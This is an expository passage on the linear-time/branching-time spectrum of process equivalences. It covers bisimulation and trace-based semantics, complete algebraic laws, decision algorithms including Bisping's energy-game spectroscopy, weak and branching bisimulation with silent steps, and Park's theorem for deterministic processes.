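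Bisimilarity ignores such duplicates, as sets do. We can represent a process as the set of all pairs ⟨x, Q⟩ where Q is the set representing a state the process can reach by doing x. The stopped process is the empty set, so a is {⟨a, ∅⟩}. The set for a+a is the same, because listing a member twice doesn't change a set. The states bc and bc+b have different sets, because only the set for bc+b contains ⟨b, ∅⟩.

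A clock that ticks forever would be represented by a set X with X = {⟨tick, X⟩}. Ordinary set theory forbids such a set because X would be contained in one of its own members. Peter Aczel's theory of non-well-founded sets allows such sets and guarantees that equations of this kind have exactly one solution. In that theory, two processes are bisimilar exactly when the same set represents them. The same set represents both turnstile models, since they satisfy the same pair of equations for "closed" and "open".

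Van Glabbeek knows of no plausible testing scenario for tree equivalence, which distinguishes processes that differ only in how many copies of a branch they have. The number of copies would matter if each one raised the probability of an outcome, but an observer who records only which events are possible can't detect it.

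## The spectrum as a whole: order, laws and algorithms

Van Glabbeek arranges the equivalences in a diagram, with trace equivalence at the bottom, bisimulation at the top and a line between two equivalences when the upper one is finer. Two routes lead up from trace equivalence. On the first, the observer learns more about what a process can't do. It runs through completed traces to failures, then divides into readiness and failure traces, which meet again in ready traces. The second lets the observer copy the process and leads to simulation. The two routes join at ready simulation, and above it come 2-nested simulation and then bisimulation. Possible futures lies off these routes, above readiness and below 2-nested simulation.

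In the table below, every observer sees the actions of a run in order, and every language contains ⊤ and aφ. The second and third columns list only what each equivalence adds to these, and ¬a is short for ¬a⊤. The formulas come from *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once*, except the formula 0 for completed traces. The login systems are a(b+cd)+a(f+ce) and a(b+ce)+a(f+cd). The firms are a(w+bc+bd)+ab(c+d) and a(w+b(c+d))+a(bc+bd).

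| Equivalence | The observer can also | Added formulas | Identifies | Separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | do nothing more | none | ab+a and ab | ab and ac |
| Completed traces | notice a stop | 0 | a(b+c) and ab+ac | ab+a and ab |
| Failures | see a refusal at the end | at the end, ¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ … | ab+ac and ab+ac+a(b+c) | a(b+c) and ab+ac |
| Readiness | see the menu at the end | at the end, any a⊤ and ¬a joined by "and" | the login systems | ab+ac and ab+ac+a(b+c) |
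| Failure traces | see refusals throughout | φ ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬b ∧ … | ab+ac and ab+ac+a(b+c) | the login systems |
| Ready traces | see menus throughout | φ joined with any a⊤ and ¬a | a(bc+bd) and abc+abd | the login systems |
| Simulation | copy the process | φ ∧ ψ | ab+a and ab | a(bc+bd) and abc+abd |
| Ready simulation | copy it and see menus | φ ∧ ψ, ¬a | abc+a(bc+bd) and a(bc+bd) | a(bc+bd) and abc+abd |
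| Possible futures | see at the end which traces remain | at the end, trace formulas and their negations joined by "and" | the firms | abc+a(bc+bd) and a(bc+bd) |
| 2-nested simulation | copy it and see which simulation formulas hold | φ ∧ ψ, ¬φ if φ is a simulation formula | abc+a(bc+b) and a(bc+b) | the firms |
| Bisimulation | copy it and control the weather | φ ∧ ψ, ¬φ | a+a and a | abc+a(bc+b) and a(bc+b) |

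The number of equivalences depends on what we count. Van Glabbeek's chapter shows twelve that had already appeared in the literature and that differ on finitely branching processes. The table omits one of them, possible worlds, which Veglioni and De Nicola proposed in 1998, after the first version of the spectrum appeared in 1990. Without it there are eleven. The chapter's total is fifteen because van Glabbeek also defines variants such as completed simulation. The list can be extended indefinitely, since nested simulation alone gives a new equivalence for every level of nesting.

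Possible worlds lies between ready traces and ready simulation. *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Strong Process Semantics* (de Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) describes its observations as deterministic trees, in which each state has at most one outgoing arrow with a given label. Both processes in pair B, a(bc+bd) and abc+abd, yield the trees abc and abd, so they are equivalent under possible worlds. Ready simulation separates them because its observer can see an offer on one b-branch and a rejection on another in the same tree.

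### Proving the order

If one language contains every formula of another, then two processes that satisfy the same formulas of the larger language also satisfy the same formulas of the smaller one. The larger language therefore gives an equivalence at least as fine, which proves every line in the diagram. For example, a failures formula is a readiness formula that mentions only impossible actions, and the formula 0 is equivalent to a failures formula that rules out every action.

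The converse, that a finer equivalence's language contains the coarser one's, depends on which formulas we include in each language. Suppose we define readiness by formulas that state, for every action, whether it is possible, such as "b is possible and every other action is impossible". Readiness is finer than failures, but its language then lacks the failures formula ¬b. De Frutos Escrig and colleagues avoid this by giving each equivalence the largest language they can, so that one equivalence is finer than another exactly when its language contains the other's. While doing this, they found a mistake in one of the standard logical characterizations.

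We need counterexamples to show that the diagram has no missing lines. The eleven equivalences in the table form 55 pairs. One equivalence is finer than the other in 45 of them, and neither is finer in the remaining ten. Simulation is incomparable with completed traces, failures, readiness, failure traces, ready traces and possible futures. Possible futures is also incomparable with failure traces, ready traces and ready simulation, and readiness is incomparable with failure traces.

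Most of these cases need no separate example. If X identifies two processes, so does everything coarser than X, and if Y separates them, so does everything finer than Y. Six equivalences in the table, from traces up to ready traces, identify the processes in pair B, and the other five separate them. None of the six therefore implies any of the five, which rules out 30 of the 65 implications that fail among the eleven equivalences. Together, the eight pairs in the table other than (ab, ac) and (a+a, a) rule out all 65.

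One of these 65 cases is new here. The two firms are equivalent under possible futures but not under failure traces. At the rival firm, an applicant may find that withdrawing is impossible, attend the interview, find that a rejection is impossible and then receive an offer. This can't happen at the first firm, because in its offices that don't allow withdrawal, an offer and a rejection are both possible after the interview.

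De Frutos Escrig and colleagues also explain why shapes repeat in the diagram. In their account, each kind of simulation has its own family of coarser equivalences based on single runs. For ready simulation, this family includes the square of failures, readiness, failure traces and ready traces. We can build a similar square from the set of traces a state still allows. Recording this set exactly at the end of a run gives possible futures. Recording only some traces that the state does not allow gives impossible futures, which later authors added to the spectrum.

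### Laws that merge processes

We can also define the equivalences by algebraic laws for finite terms, which are terms built from 0, prefixes and the plus. As Aceto, Fokkink and Ingólfsdóttir (2007), in *Ready to Preorder*, recall, four laws are enough for bisimulation:

- the order of the summands doesn't matter, so x + y = y + x;
- their grouping doesn't matter either, so (x + y) + z = x + (y + z);
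- repeating a summand changes nothing, so x + x = x;
- adding the stopped process changes nothing, so x + 0 = x.

Bisimilarity obeys all four laws. The laws are also complete, meaning that we can derive p = q from them whenever the finite terms p and q are bisimilar. We can prove this by induction on the length of the terms. Each summand ap′ of p has a matching summand aq′ of q, with p′ and q′ bisimilar. Since p′ and q′ are shorter than p and q, we may assume that we can derive p′ = q′, and hence ap′ = aq′. The law x + x = x then lets us add ap′ to q without changing q. Doing this for every summand of p gives q = q + p. The same argument with p and q exchanged gives p = p + q, so p = q.

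Under the law x + x = x, the number of copies of a branch doesn't matter. The other three laws alone give tree equivalence if we count a + a as having two arrows.

Equivalences coarser than bisimulation need further laws, and van Glabbeek gives complete sets for twelve semantics. Each row of the next table lists the laws added to the four for bisimulation.

| Equivalence | Added laws | What the laws erase |
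|---|---|---|
| Ready simulation | a(bx+by+z) = a(bx+by+z) + a(bx+z) | a branch with fewer ways to do b but the same menu |
| Ready traces | ax + ay = a(x+y), if x and y have the same menu | when a choice is made, if the menu doesn't show it |
| Failure traces | the law for ready traces, and ax + ay = ax + ay + a(x+y) | also a branch that combines the options of two others |
| Readiness | a(bx+u) + a(by+v) = a(bx+by+u) + a(bx+by+v) | the link between the menu after a and what follows b |
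| Failures | the law for readiness, and ax + a(y+z) = ax + a(x+y) + a(y+z) | also a branch that only adds options to another |
| Completed traces | a(bx+u) + a(cy+v) = a(bx+cy+u+v) | when a choice is made, unless one branch has stopped |
| Simulation | a(x+y) = a(x+y) + ax | a branch with fewer options than another |
| Traces | ax + ay = a(x+y) | when any choice is made |

With these laws, the earlier examples become short calculations. In pair B, bc and bd have the same menu, so the law for ready traces gives abc + abd = a(bc+bd). Setting x = 0 and y = b in the simulation law gives ab = ab + a, which equates the cash machine that always pays with the one that sometimes keeps the card. For the login systems, applying the readiness law with c as the shared action turns the first system, a(b+cd) + a(f+ce), into a(b+cd+ce) + a(f+cd+ce). The second becomes the same term, because under this law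 both servers can use either catalogue.

The trace law is complete because it lets us merge any two arrows that leave the same state with the same label. Merging until no such pair remains turns a term into the tree of its trace set, so two terms with the same traces become the same tree.

We can also derive the trace law from two weaker ones. Using the simulation law twice gives a(x+y) = a(x+y) + ax + ay, and the second law for failure traces gives ax + ay = ax + ay + a(x+y). The right-hand sides are the same sum, so ax + ay = a(x+y). Therefore, on finite terms, any equivalence coarser than both simulation and failure trace equivalence is at least as coarse as trace equivalence, provided it lets us replace equivalent parts inside a prefix or a sum.

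Aceto and colleagues give a recipe for obtaining such laws from one-sided ones. A one-sided law t ≼ u means that u allows every observation that t allows. For ready simulation, the only one needed beyond the four equations is ax ≼ ax + ay, since another way of doing a doesn't change the menu. For each law t ≼ u, the recipe adds two equations:

- t + u = u
- b(t+z) + b(u+z) = b(u+z), for every action b

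With t = ax and u = ax + ay, the upper equation already follows from the laws for bisimulation, and the lower one is the law for ready simulation with a and b swapped. For simulation, we start from x ≼ x + y, which holds because extra options never prevent a process from matching a step. The recipe then gives the simulation law. Aceto and colleagues prove that the recipe turns a complete set of one-sided laws into a complete set of equations for every equivalence from ready simulation down to traces. Some equivalences outside this range have no finite complete set of laws.

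### The cost of deciding one equivalence

Laws show which finite terms are equivalent, but most models contain loops, so we need an algorithm that works on their states. For a finite system with n states and m arrows, the partition refinement method of Kanellakis and Smolka decides bisimilarity in at most n − 1 rounds. Each round looks at each arrow once, so the time grows at most like mn. Paige and Tarjan reduced the time to about m log n by rescanning only the arrows that lead into the smaller part when a block splits. Each time their algorithm rescans an arrow, the block that arrow leads to is at most half as large as before, so it rescans each arrow at most log₂ n times, which is at most 20 times for a million states.

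Simulation takes longer to compute than bisimilarity. Bisimilar states form blocks, but one state may simulate another without the reverse being true, so an algorithm has to keep track of pairs of states. *Process Equivalence Problems as Energy Games* (Bisping, 2023) gives the running time as cubic. Ready simulation and 2-nested simulation also have polynomial algorithms. The one for ready simulation starts with only the pairs that have equal menus, and the one for 2-nested simulation starts with only the pairs that are simulation equivalent.

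Trace equivalence makes the fewest distinctions in the table but is much harder to decide than bisimilarity. For bisimilarity, the defender must answer each step with one particular state, so there are only n² pairs of states to consider. For traces, the state that matches a step may depend on the whole rest of the sequence, so an algorithm has to work with the sets of states from the subset construction, and there may be exponentially many of them.

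For example, take a machine with states s₀ to s₂₀. State s₀ has an a-arrow and a b-arrow to itself and another a-arrow to s₁. Each state from s₁ to s₁₉ has an a-arrow and a b-arrow to the next state. The only arrow from s₂₀ is a c-arrow back to s₀. After a sequence of a's and b's, the machine may be in s₁ exactly if the last input was a, in s₂ exactly if the input before that was a, and so on. The set of possible states therefore records the last 20 inputs, so a machine with 21 states gives 2²⁰ sets, more than a million.

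We can compare two machines without storing all these sets by following one trace at a time and remembering only the two current sets. This takes little memory but possibly exponential time. Bisping notes that deciding trace equivalence is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible. Failures and readiness equivalence lead to the same difficulty, because we decide them by attaching menus to the same sets of states. Hüttel and Shukla's survey of these problems for finite systems found that, throughout the spectrum, equivalences based on simulation have polynomial-time algorithms, while those based on traces are as hard as trace equivalence.

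### Deciding all of them at once

Testing one equivalence after another shows which of them hold for a pair, but it repeats much of the work. *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once*, by Bisping, Jansen and Nestmann, replaces the separate tests with a single search for the cheapest formulas that separate the two processes. The authors call this spectroscopy, after the method that measures the mix of wavelengths in light. Bisping's 2023 paper gives each formula a price made up of six numbers:

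1. the longest chain of actions nested inside one another;
2. the depth to which conjunctions are nested;
3. the length of the longest chain in the deepest positive part of a conjunction;
4. the same for the other positive parts;
5. the same for the negated parts;
6. the depth to which negations are nested.

A negation must appear inside a conjunction, so ¬b⊤ counts as a conjunction with one part. The price counts the deepest positive part separately because in failure traces and ready traces one part of each conjunction continues the run, while the others only check which actions are available.

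Each equivalence has a budget of six numbers, each an upper limit on one feature of its formulas. *Generalized Equivalence Checking of Concurrent Programs* (Bisping, 2025), a draft thesis, gives budgets in its chapter *Context*. Trace equivalence has the budget (∞, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) because its formulas may contain any number of actions but no conjunctions. If one budget is at least as large as another in every place, its equivalence is at least as fine. Six numbers can't express completed traces or possible worlds, which need a different kind of conjunction.

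Two formulas distinguish the processes in pair A, ab+ac and a(b+c). The formula a¬b⊤ holds of ab+ac but not of a(b+c), and its price is (2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The formula a(b⊤ ∧ c⊤) holds of a(b+c) but not of ab+ac, and its price is (2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The table shows which budgets cover each price.

| Equivalence | Budget | Covers a¬b⊤ | Covers a(b⊤ ∧ c⊤) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | ∞, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | no | no |
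| Failures | ∞, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | yes | no |
| Readiness | ∞, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| Failure traces | ∞, ∞, ∞, 0, 1, 1 | yes | no |
| Ready traces | ∞, ∞, ∞, 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| Simulation | ∞, ∞, ∞, ∞, 0, 0 | no | yes |
| Ready simulation | ∞, ∞, ∞, ∞, 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| Possible futures | ∞, 1, ∞, ∞, ∞, 1 | yes | yes |
| 2-nested simulation | ∞, ∞, ∞, ∞, ∞, 1 | yes | yes |
| Bisimulation | ∞, ∞, ∞, ∞, ∞, ∞ | yes | yes |

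Of these ten equivalences, only trace equivalence identifies pair A, because its logic is the only one that can express neither formula. The separate columns also give the one-sided comparisons. The logic for failures can't express a(b⊤ ∧ c⊤), so every failure pair of a(b+c) is also one of ab+ac. The logic for simulation can't express a¬b⊤, so a(b+c) can simulate ab+ac.

To find such formulas, Bisping uses an energy game, in which an attacker pays for each move out of a budget. The attacker tries to show that a process p differs from every process in a set Q. With the budget (2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the attacker can win from p = ab+ac and Q = {a(b+c)}:

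1. The attacker performs a and moves p to c, so Q becomes {b+c}. This costs one action and leaves (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1).
2. The attacker plays a conjunction, which forces the defender to name a state in Q that is supposed to match c. The defender can only name b+c. This leaves (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1).
3. The attacker pays for a negation and swaps the sides, so that p is now b+c and Q is {c}. This leaves (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0).
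4. The attacker performs b. The state c can't do b, so Q becomes empty, and the defender has no state left to name. This leaves (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

The moves give the formula a¬b⊤. An attacker who may not use conjunctions cannot force the defender to name a state, and so can win only by performing a trace that empties Q. When the attacker is limited to trace formulas, the game is therefore the set comparison that decides trace equivalence.

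The chapter *Spectroscopy of the Strong Equivalence Spectrum* uses these costs for the moves. The 2023 paper also assigns a cost to the conjunction that ends the game, so its second number is one higher.

The algorithm computes, for every position, the smallest budgets with which the attacker can win. It starts where the defender has no move, since the attacker needs nothing there, and works backward, adding the budget each move uses. The attacker needs enough for every choice the defender could make, while at the attacker's own choices the algorithm keeps every budget that isn't larger than some other winning budget. Bisping proves that some formula within an equivalence's budget separates p from q exactly when one of these smallest winning budgets fits within that equivalence's budget. Running the algorithm once in each direction therefore settles every equivalence that has a budget.

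Some pairs have several minimal budgets. For a(b+c) against ab+ac, the attacker can also win with (2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2), using the formula ¬a¬b⊤. In the table, only bisimulation allows the formula's two nested negations.

The game is hard to solve because Q can be any set of states, which creates many positions. In the 2022 algorithm, the attacker could also divide Q into groups in every possible way, and a set of ten states has 115,975 such divisions. The 2023 game allows fewer moves but still takes doubly exponential time in its full form. Bisping then shows that, for the usual equivalences, the attacker needs only a few ways of dividing Q, all based on comparing menus. Also limiting the size of the numbers in the budgets reduces the time to 2^O(n) for n states. A much better bound is unlikely because the game also decides trace equivalence.

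This makes small practical cases feasible. One of Bisping's tests compares Peterson's mutual exclusion protocol with a specification that forbids two users from entering a critical section at the same time. The full energy game has 348,474 moves and took 23 seconds, while the restricted one has 2,363 moves and took 0.15 seconds. The 2022 algorithm ran out of memory on the same example. Bisping found that trace equivalence and bisimilarity mostly coincide in a standard collection of larger systems, so he warns that tests on it may miss errors that appear only when the two differ.

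Later work has checked and extended the method. According to *Context*, Mattes (2024) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to show that the prices in the 2023 version separate the same processes as van Glabbeek's formulas. *One Energy Game for the Spectrum between Branching Bisimilarity and Weak Trace Semantics* (Bisping and Jansen, 2024) adapts the game to processes with silent steps. The thesis chapter *Spectroscopy for the Weak Spectrum* explains that this version needs eight numbers instead of six because its attacker can use four kinds of non-empty conjunction.

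## Silent steps: comparing models at different levels of detail

The equivalences so far compare two models step by step, so they distinguish models that divide the same events into different numbers of steps. A robot's planning program, for example, usually treats grasping a cup as a single action that succeeds whenever its conditions hold. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) compares a domestic robot and a factory robot that have the same actions at this level. But the factory robot has to switch on its camera some time before it grasps anything, and the domestic robot has to calibrate its arm, which it can't do near an obstacle. A detailed model of either robot includes steps that the planner's model leaves out.

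To compare the two models, we can replace every action in the detailed model that isn't in the planner's model with a silent step, τ. Process theorists call this hiding. Silent steps can also arise without hiding, as in Milner's language CCS, where two parts of a system produce a silent step whenever they communicate.

Hiding achieves little if we still treat τ like any other action, because a, τa and aτ remain three inequivalent processes. A weak equivalence allows extra silent steps before and after the visible ones. We call the equivalences from earlier sections strong when we need to distinguish them from their weak versions.

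### Weak traces and weak bisimulation

We write p ⇒ q if p can become q by zero or more silent steps. A weak trace of p is a sequence of visible actions that p can perform with any number of silent steps before, between and after them. Two processes are weakly trace equivalent if they have the same weak traces.

Milner's weak bisimulation, which he called observation equivalence, is a relation R that meets two conditions:

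- if p R q and p –a→ p′ for a visible action a, then q ⇒ q₁ –a→ q₂ ⇒ q′ for some q₁, q₂ and q′ with p′ R q′;
- if p R q and p –τ→ p′, then q ⇒ q′ for some q′ with p′ R q′.

The same conditions must hold with p and q exchanged. If neither process has silent steps, this is ordinary bisimulation.

Silent steps can matter even though nobody sees them. Suppose two kiosks sell train tickets (a) and bus tickets (b). The kiosk a+b offers both until someone buys one. The kiosk a+τb may silently stop selling train tickets, leaving only bus tickets. Both have the weak traces ε, a and b, and each can weakly simulate the other, but they are not weakly bisimilar. When a+τb silently moves to b, the other kiosk can only stay at a+b, which still sells train tickets, while b does not.

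The same example shows that weak bisimulation is not compositional for the plus. The processes b and τb are weakly bisimilar, but adding the option a to each gives the two kiosks, which are not weakly bisimilar. Bergstra and Klop repaired this with a root condition, under which the start state of one process may be related only to the start state of the other. Then b and τb differ, because the state after the silent step of τb would have to be related to the start of b. The resulting equivalence is the coarsest one that is compositional for the plus and at least as fine as weak bisimulation.

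Milner showed that three laws, added to those for strong bisimulation, are complete for this repaired version on finite terms:

- aτx = ax
- τx = τx + x
- a(τx+y) = a(τx+y) + ax

### When silent steps blur a choice

Bisimulation is supposed to preserve the moments at which a process makes its choices. In 1989, van Glabbeek and Weijland argued in *Branching Time and Abstraction in Bisimulation Semantics* that weak bisimulation doesn't fully do this. Their example is a(τb+c) and a(τb+c)+ab, which are weakly bisimilar by the last of Milner's laws.

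Let a be sending in a job application, b the interview and c withdrawing. In a(τb+c), every applicant can withdraw after applying, until the employer silently closes the file. In a(τb+c)+ab, the employer closes some files on receipt, and those applicants can never withdraw. Weak bisimulation still equates the two processes, because a(τb+c) can match the a-step that leads straight to b by doing a and then τ. This passes through τb+c, where withdrawal is possible, but the definition puts no condition on the states in between.

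The difference matters for a goal such as "every run eventually reaches a state where withdrawal is possible". The process a(τb+c) meets this goal and a(τb+c)+ab doesn't. The longer version of the paper, *Branching Time and Abstraction*, uses this kind of property to show that no logic with such an "eventually" operator can separate exactly the pairs of processes that aren't weakly bisimilar.

Branching bisimulation closes the gap by putting conditions on the states just before and just after the visible action. It is a relation R such that if p R q and p –a→ p′, where a may be τ, then one of the following holds:

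- a is τ and p′ R q;
- q ⇒ q₁ –a→ q′ for some q₁ and q′ with p R q₁ and p′ R q′.

The same must hold with p and q exchanged. q may take silent steps before it answers, but it must still match p when it performs a. In the application example, a(τb+c) can answer the a-step to b only by moving to τb+c. Branching bisimulation would then have to relate b to τb+c, which is impossible because only τb+c allows c.

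Van Glabbeek and Weijland also describe branching bisimulation in terms of colours. Suppose we colour the states so that two states share a colour only if the same sequences of actions and colours are possible from both. We then delete a silent step from a run only if the states before and after it have the same colour. Two processes are branching bisimilar exactly when some colouring of this kind gives them the same coloured runs. The deleted silent steps are called inert, and they don't change which options are available. The silent step of the kiosk a+τb is not inert, because it changes what customers can buy.

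Two variants between weak and branching bisimulation each impose only one of the extra conditions. In the table, q₁ is the state just before the visible action and q₂ is the state just after it.

| Variant | p R q₁ required | p′ R q₂ required | τa+b and τa+a+b | a(τb+c) and a(τb+c)+ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | no | no | same | same |
| Delay | no | yes | same | differ |
| Eta | yes | no | differ | same |
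| Branching | yes | yes | differ | differ |

In τa+b, the option b is always gone before a happens. In τa+a+b, a can happen while b is still possible.

All four variants agree if one of the two processes has no silent steps. Suppose p has none and is weakly bisimilar to q. Whenever q takes a silent step, p can match it only by staying where it is, so every state that q reaches silently is still weakly bisimilar to p. Now suppose q matches p –a→ p′ by q ⇒ q₁ –a→ q₂ ⇒ q′. Then q₁ is weakly bisimilar to p, which is one of the two extra conditions. It also means that p can match the step from q₁ to q₂ by moving to some p″ that is weakly bisimilar to q₂. Since p″ has no silent steps either, it is weakly bisimilar to q′ as well, and hence to p′. So p′ is weakly bisimilar to q₂, which is the other condition.

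In the usual check of a detailed model against a coarse one, all the silent steps come from hiding details of the detailed model, and weak and branching bisimulation agree. Van Glabbeek and Weijland report that every protocol verification they knew of that used weak bisimulation was of this kind, so each one also holds for branching bisimulation. The choice between the two can matter when both models have silent steps, for instance when an agent compares two detailed models.

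Branching bisimilarity is harder to prove transitive. An equivalence must be transitive, meaning that if p agrees with q and q agrees with r, then p agrees with r. According to Bisping's thesis chapter *Recharting the Weak Silent-Step Spectrum*, nobody had proved this for branching bisimilarity until Basten published a surprisingly complex proof in 1996.

### Tracing steps backward

With an undo button, an observer of runs can test simulation. We can also let both players in the bisimulation game undo steps. *Back and Forth Bisimulations* (De Nicola, Montanari and Vaandrager, 1990) works out what this adds. In its definition, related processes must match each other's steps backward as well as forward.

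They allow a process to go back only along the path by which it came, so the relation holds between histories rather than states. If a process could go back along any arrow into its current state, an observer could learn which paths meet. Suppose that in one graph, doing a then b leads to the same state as doing b then a, while in another graph the two orders lead to different states. In the first graph, an observer could do a, then b, and then undo a. This would be impossible in the second graph, although the two graphs are bisimilar.

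With this restriction, allowing backward steps doesn't change which processes are strongly bisimilar. Two bisimilar processes can follow each other through related states, and those states are still related when the processes go back.

Backward steps do make a difference to weak bisimulation. Suppose a(τb+c)+ab does a and reaches b directly. The process a(τb+c) has to match this by doing a and then τ to reach b. The observer then undoes the τ, which returns a(τb+c) to the state τb+c. The other process has no silent step to undo, so it stays at b. Now τb+c can do c, but b cannot.

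De Nicola and colleagues proved that weak bisimulation with backward steps is the same as branching bisimulation. Adding backward steps to the delay and eta variants also gives branching bisimulation, and adding them to branching bisimulation changes nothing. They take this as evidence that branching bisimulation is a natural notion.

### When weak bisimulation is too strict

Even weak bisimulation can separate systems that a user would want to treat as the same. *Recharting the Weak Silent-Step Spectrum* takes an example from Bell's work on compilers that run parts of a program in parallel. A program computes a value, prints a header (h) and then prints the value, which is either a or b. Since the header doesn't depend on the value, the compiler may print it while the computation is still going on. If we leave out the silent steps that only synchronize the two tasks, the programs are

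τha + τhb and τha + τhb + h(τa+τb).

The two programs have the same weak traces, but only the parallel program can reach a state where the header has been output and both values are still possible. The sequential program therefore can't weakly simulate the parallel one.

Contrasimulation is loose enough to equate them. If p R q and p performs some sequence of visible actions and silent steps to reach p′, then q must be able to perform the same visible actions and reach some q′ with q′ R p′, so the two sides swap places after each match. When the parallel program moves to τa+τb, the sequential one can answer by moving to a. Then τa+τb only has to match a, and it can do so by silently choosing a. One process may therefore commit to a choice earlier than the other, as long as the other can silently make the same choice later.

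### Endless internal activity

A process diverges if it can take silent steps forever. Take three ways to fetch a file, where a is the file arriving:

- the process a, which delivers the file;
- X = τX + a, which may deliver the file or silently retry, any number of times;
- Y = τY + τa, which may also retry any number of times, but can silently settle into a state where the file is ready.

All three are weakly bisimilar, and branching bisimilar if we use the definition above unchanged. Every retry is inert because it leads back to the same state. Treating X as equivalent to a is reasonable if we assume X won't retry forever. If it might, a user of X could wait forever for a file that a is certain to deliver. Van Glabbeek and Weijland avoid the question by considering only processes that don't diverge.

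A stricter option considers stable states, which have no silent steps. A relation R is stability-respecting if, whenever p R q and p is stable, q can silently reach a stable state that is also related to p. This condition separates X from a, because X has a silent step for as long as the file is missing. It doesn't separate Y from a, since Y can silently reach the stable state a. To separate Y from a, we must also compare divergence, meaning whether each of two related states can take silent steps forever.

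Every equivalence in the spectrum needs decisions like these. For failures, we must also decide whether a process can refuse an action only in a stable state, or whether it also refuses any action that it can't perform after any number of silent steps. Van Glabbeek's 1993 classification of equivalences with silent steps therefore contains far more notions than the classification without them. According to *One Energy Game for the Spectrum between Branching Bisimilarity and Weak Trace*, the 1993 classification distinguishes 155 kinds of observability, which he derived from five dimensions of testing scenarios. His classification has appeared only as an extended abstract, in two versions.

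The decision about refusals affects whether hiding is safe. Suppose a machine performs a start action, chooses a or b, and then idles any number of times before performing the chosen action. The choice is final in a firm machine but may change each time a fickle machine idles. While idling is visible, the two machines are readiness equivalent, because after the start action and any number of idles, each can have either the menu {idle, a} or the menu {idle, b}.

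If we hide the idling, failures equivalence that counts refusals in unstable states distinguishes the two machines, although it treated them as equivalent before. After the start, the firm machine may be in a state from which b can never happen, while the fickle one can always still reach b. *One Energy Game for the Spectrum between Branching Bisimilarity and Weak Trace* uses this example to refute a published claim that hiding preserves this equivalence. If we count refusals only in stable states, the machines stay equivalent, since neither has a stable state between the start and the final action, but we then ignore whether b can still happen, which matters to anyone waiting for it.

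Strong bisimulation doesn't have this problem. If a relation matches every step with a step of the same name, it still does after we rename the same actions to τ in both processes.

### One game for the weak equivalences

With so many notions, it helps to compute which ones hold for a given pair. Bisping and Jansen (2023), in *Linear-Time-Branching-Time Spectroscopy Accounting for Silent Steps*, extended the energy game to do this for equivalences from weak traces up to stability-respecting branching bisimilarity. The attacker still pays for each move from a budget, but now has to pay separately for four kinds of "and", depending on when the joined conditions must hold:

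- at once, before any silent step;
- after some silent steps;
- in a stable state;
- at the moment of a particular step.

Branching bisimulation needs the last kind. For example, the formula "after some silent steps, b can happen immediately and a is still possible" holds for a+τb+b but not for a+τb. No formula for delay bisimulation separates this pair, so the algorithm reports them as delay bisimilar but not branching bisimilar.

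The method takes exponential time, so it suits small examples. It took about a tenth of a second for the firm and fickle machines. Students in Berlin checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL and found and repaired several flaws. The game doesn't yet cover equivalences that compare divergence directly, though Bisping and Jansen expect it can be extended to them.

### Models with different time steps

Hiding partly solves the problem of comparing two models when one takes two steps where the other takes one. Suppose an agent stands at a junction and can go left (l) or right (r). The coarse model, l+r, represents each move as a single step. The fine model splits each move into two half-steps, one of which we hide.

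If we hide the first half-step, the fine model is τl+τr. This isn't weakly bisimilar to l+r, because the silent step removes an option. If we hide the last half-step, the fine model is lτ+rτ, which is branching bisimilar to l+r. The models therefore agree only if the name of the move stays on the half-step that commits the agent.

The result changes if the agent can turn back halfway. Suppose we again hide the first half-step, and also hide the half-step back to the junction. The agent can still go either way at any point before it completes the move, so the fine model is now branching bisimilar to l+r. But the agent can also step back and forth forever without arriving anywhere, which is impossible in the coarse model, so the two models agree only if we ignore divergence.

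In de Blanc's models, every time step gives the agent an observation, so a step is silent only if the agent decides to disregard its observation. The equivalences take that decision as given. They also treat silent steps as unobserved moves by the system, whereas the agent itself chooses the half-steps in the corridor.

For an agent's own actions, we can instead map each coarse action to a small program of fine ones. Hofmann does this for robots with noisy sensors and movements. He maps a high-level program without probabilities to a detailed program with them, defines a version of bisimulation that guarantees the two are equivalent, and demonstrates it on an example. A planner can then reason with the high-level program and ignore the noise.

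The robots also show how such a mapping can fail. Let m be driving to the table and g grasping the cup. The planner's model is mg. Suppose the domestic robot can grasp only if it calibrated its arm before driving, and it can't leave the table again. If we hide calibration, its detailed model is τmg + m, where the m branch is a robot that skipped calibration and can't grasp anything when it arrives. The two models have the same weak traces, but they aren't weakly bisimilar. The planner can remove the difference by including calibration as a separate action.

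Weak equivalences also ignore duration. A process that takes ten silent steps after the action *a* is equivalent to one that takes a million, even if only the first meets a deadline. Hofmann gives the example of a robot that must never lift a heavy object for more than ten seconds, because that may overload its arm. He models such limits with timed automata, which are transition systems with clocks.

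## When the differences disappear: deterministic models

Park proved in 1981 that two deterministic processes with the same traces are bisimilar. All the equivalences from traces to bisimulation therefore coincide on deterministic processes. This is why at least one process was nondeterministic in every pair on which two equivalences in van Glabbeek's diagram disagreed.

### Park's theorem

To prove the theorem, we relate two deterministic processes p and q whenever T(p) = T(q), and show that this relation is a bisimulation. Suppose p –a→ p′. Then a is a trace of p and therefore of q, so q –a→ q′ for some q′. Since p is deterministic, p′ is the only state it can reach by a, so the traces of p′ are exactly the sequences σ for which aσ is a trace of p. Likewise, the traces of q′ are exactly the sequences σ for which aσ is a trace of q. Since T(p) = T(q), p′ and q′ have the same traces. Both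 are deterministic, so the relation contains the pair (p′, q′). The same argument with p and q exchanged proves the other condition for a bisimulation.

Van Glabbeek shows that the unfoldings of the two processes are even isomorphic, because each trace belongs to exactly one path in each process. The graphs may still differ. For example, the two turnstile models are both deterministic and have the same traces, but one has two states and the other has four.

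Deterministic models also take little computation to compare. Each trace leads to a single pair of states, one in each model, so an algorithm can follow both models at once and check that every pair it reaches has equal menus. Two models with 1,000 states each have at most a million such pairs. For a nondeterministic model of that size, the subset construction can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 sets.

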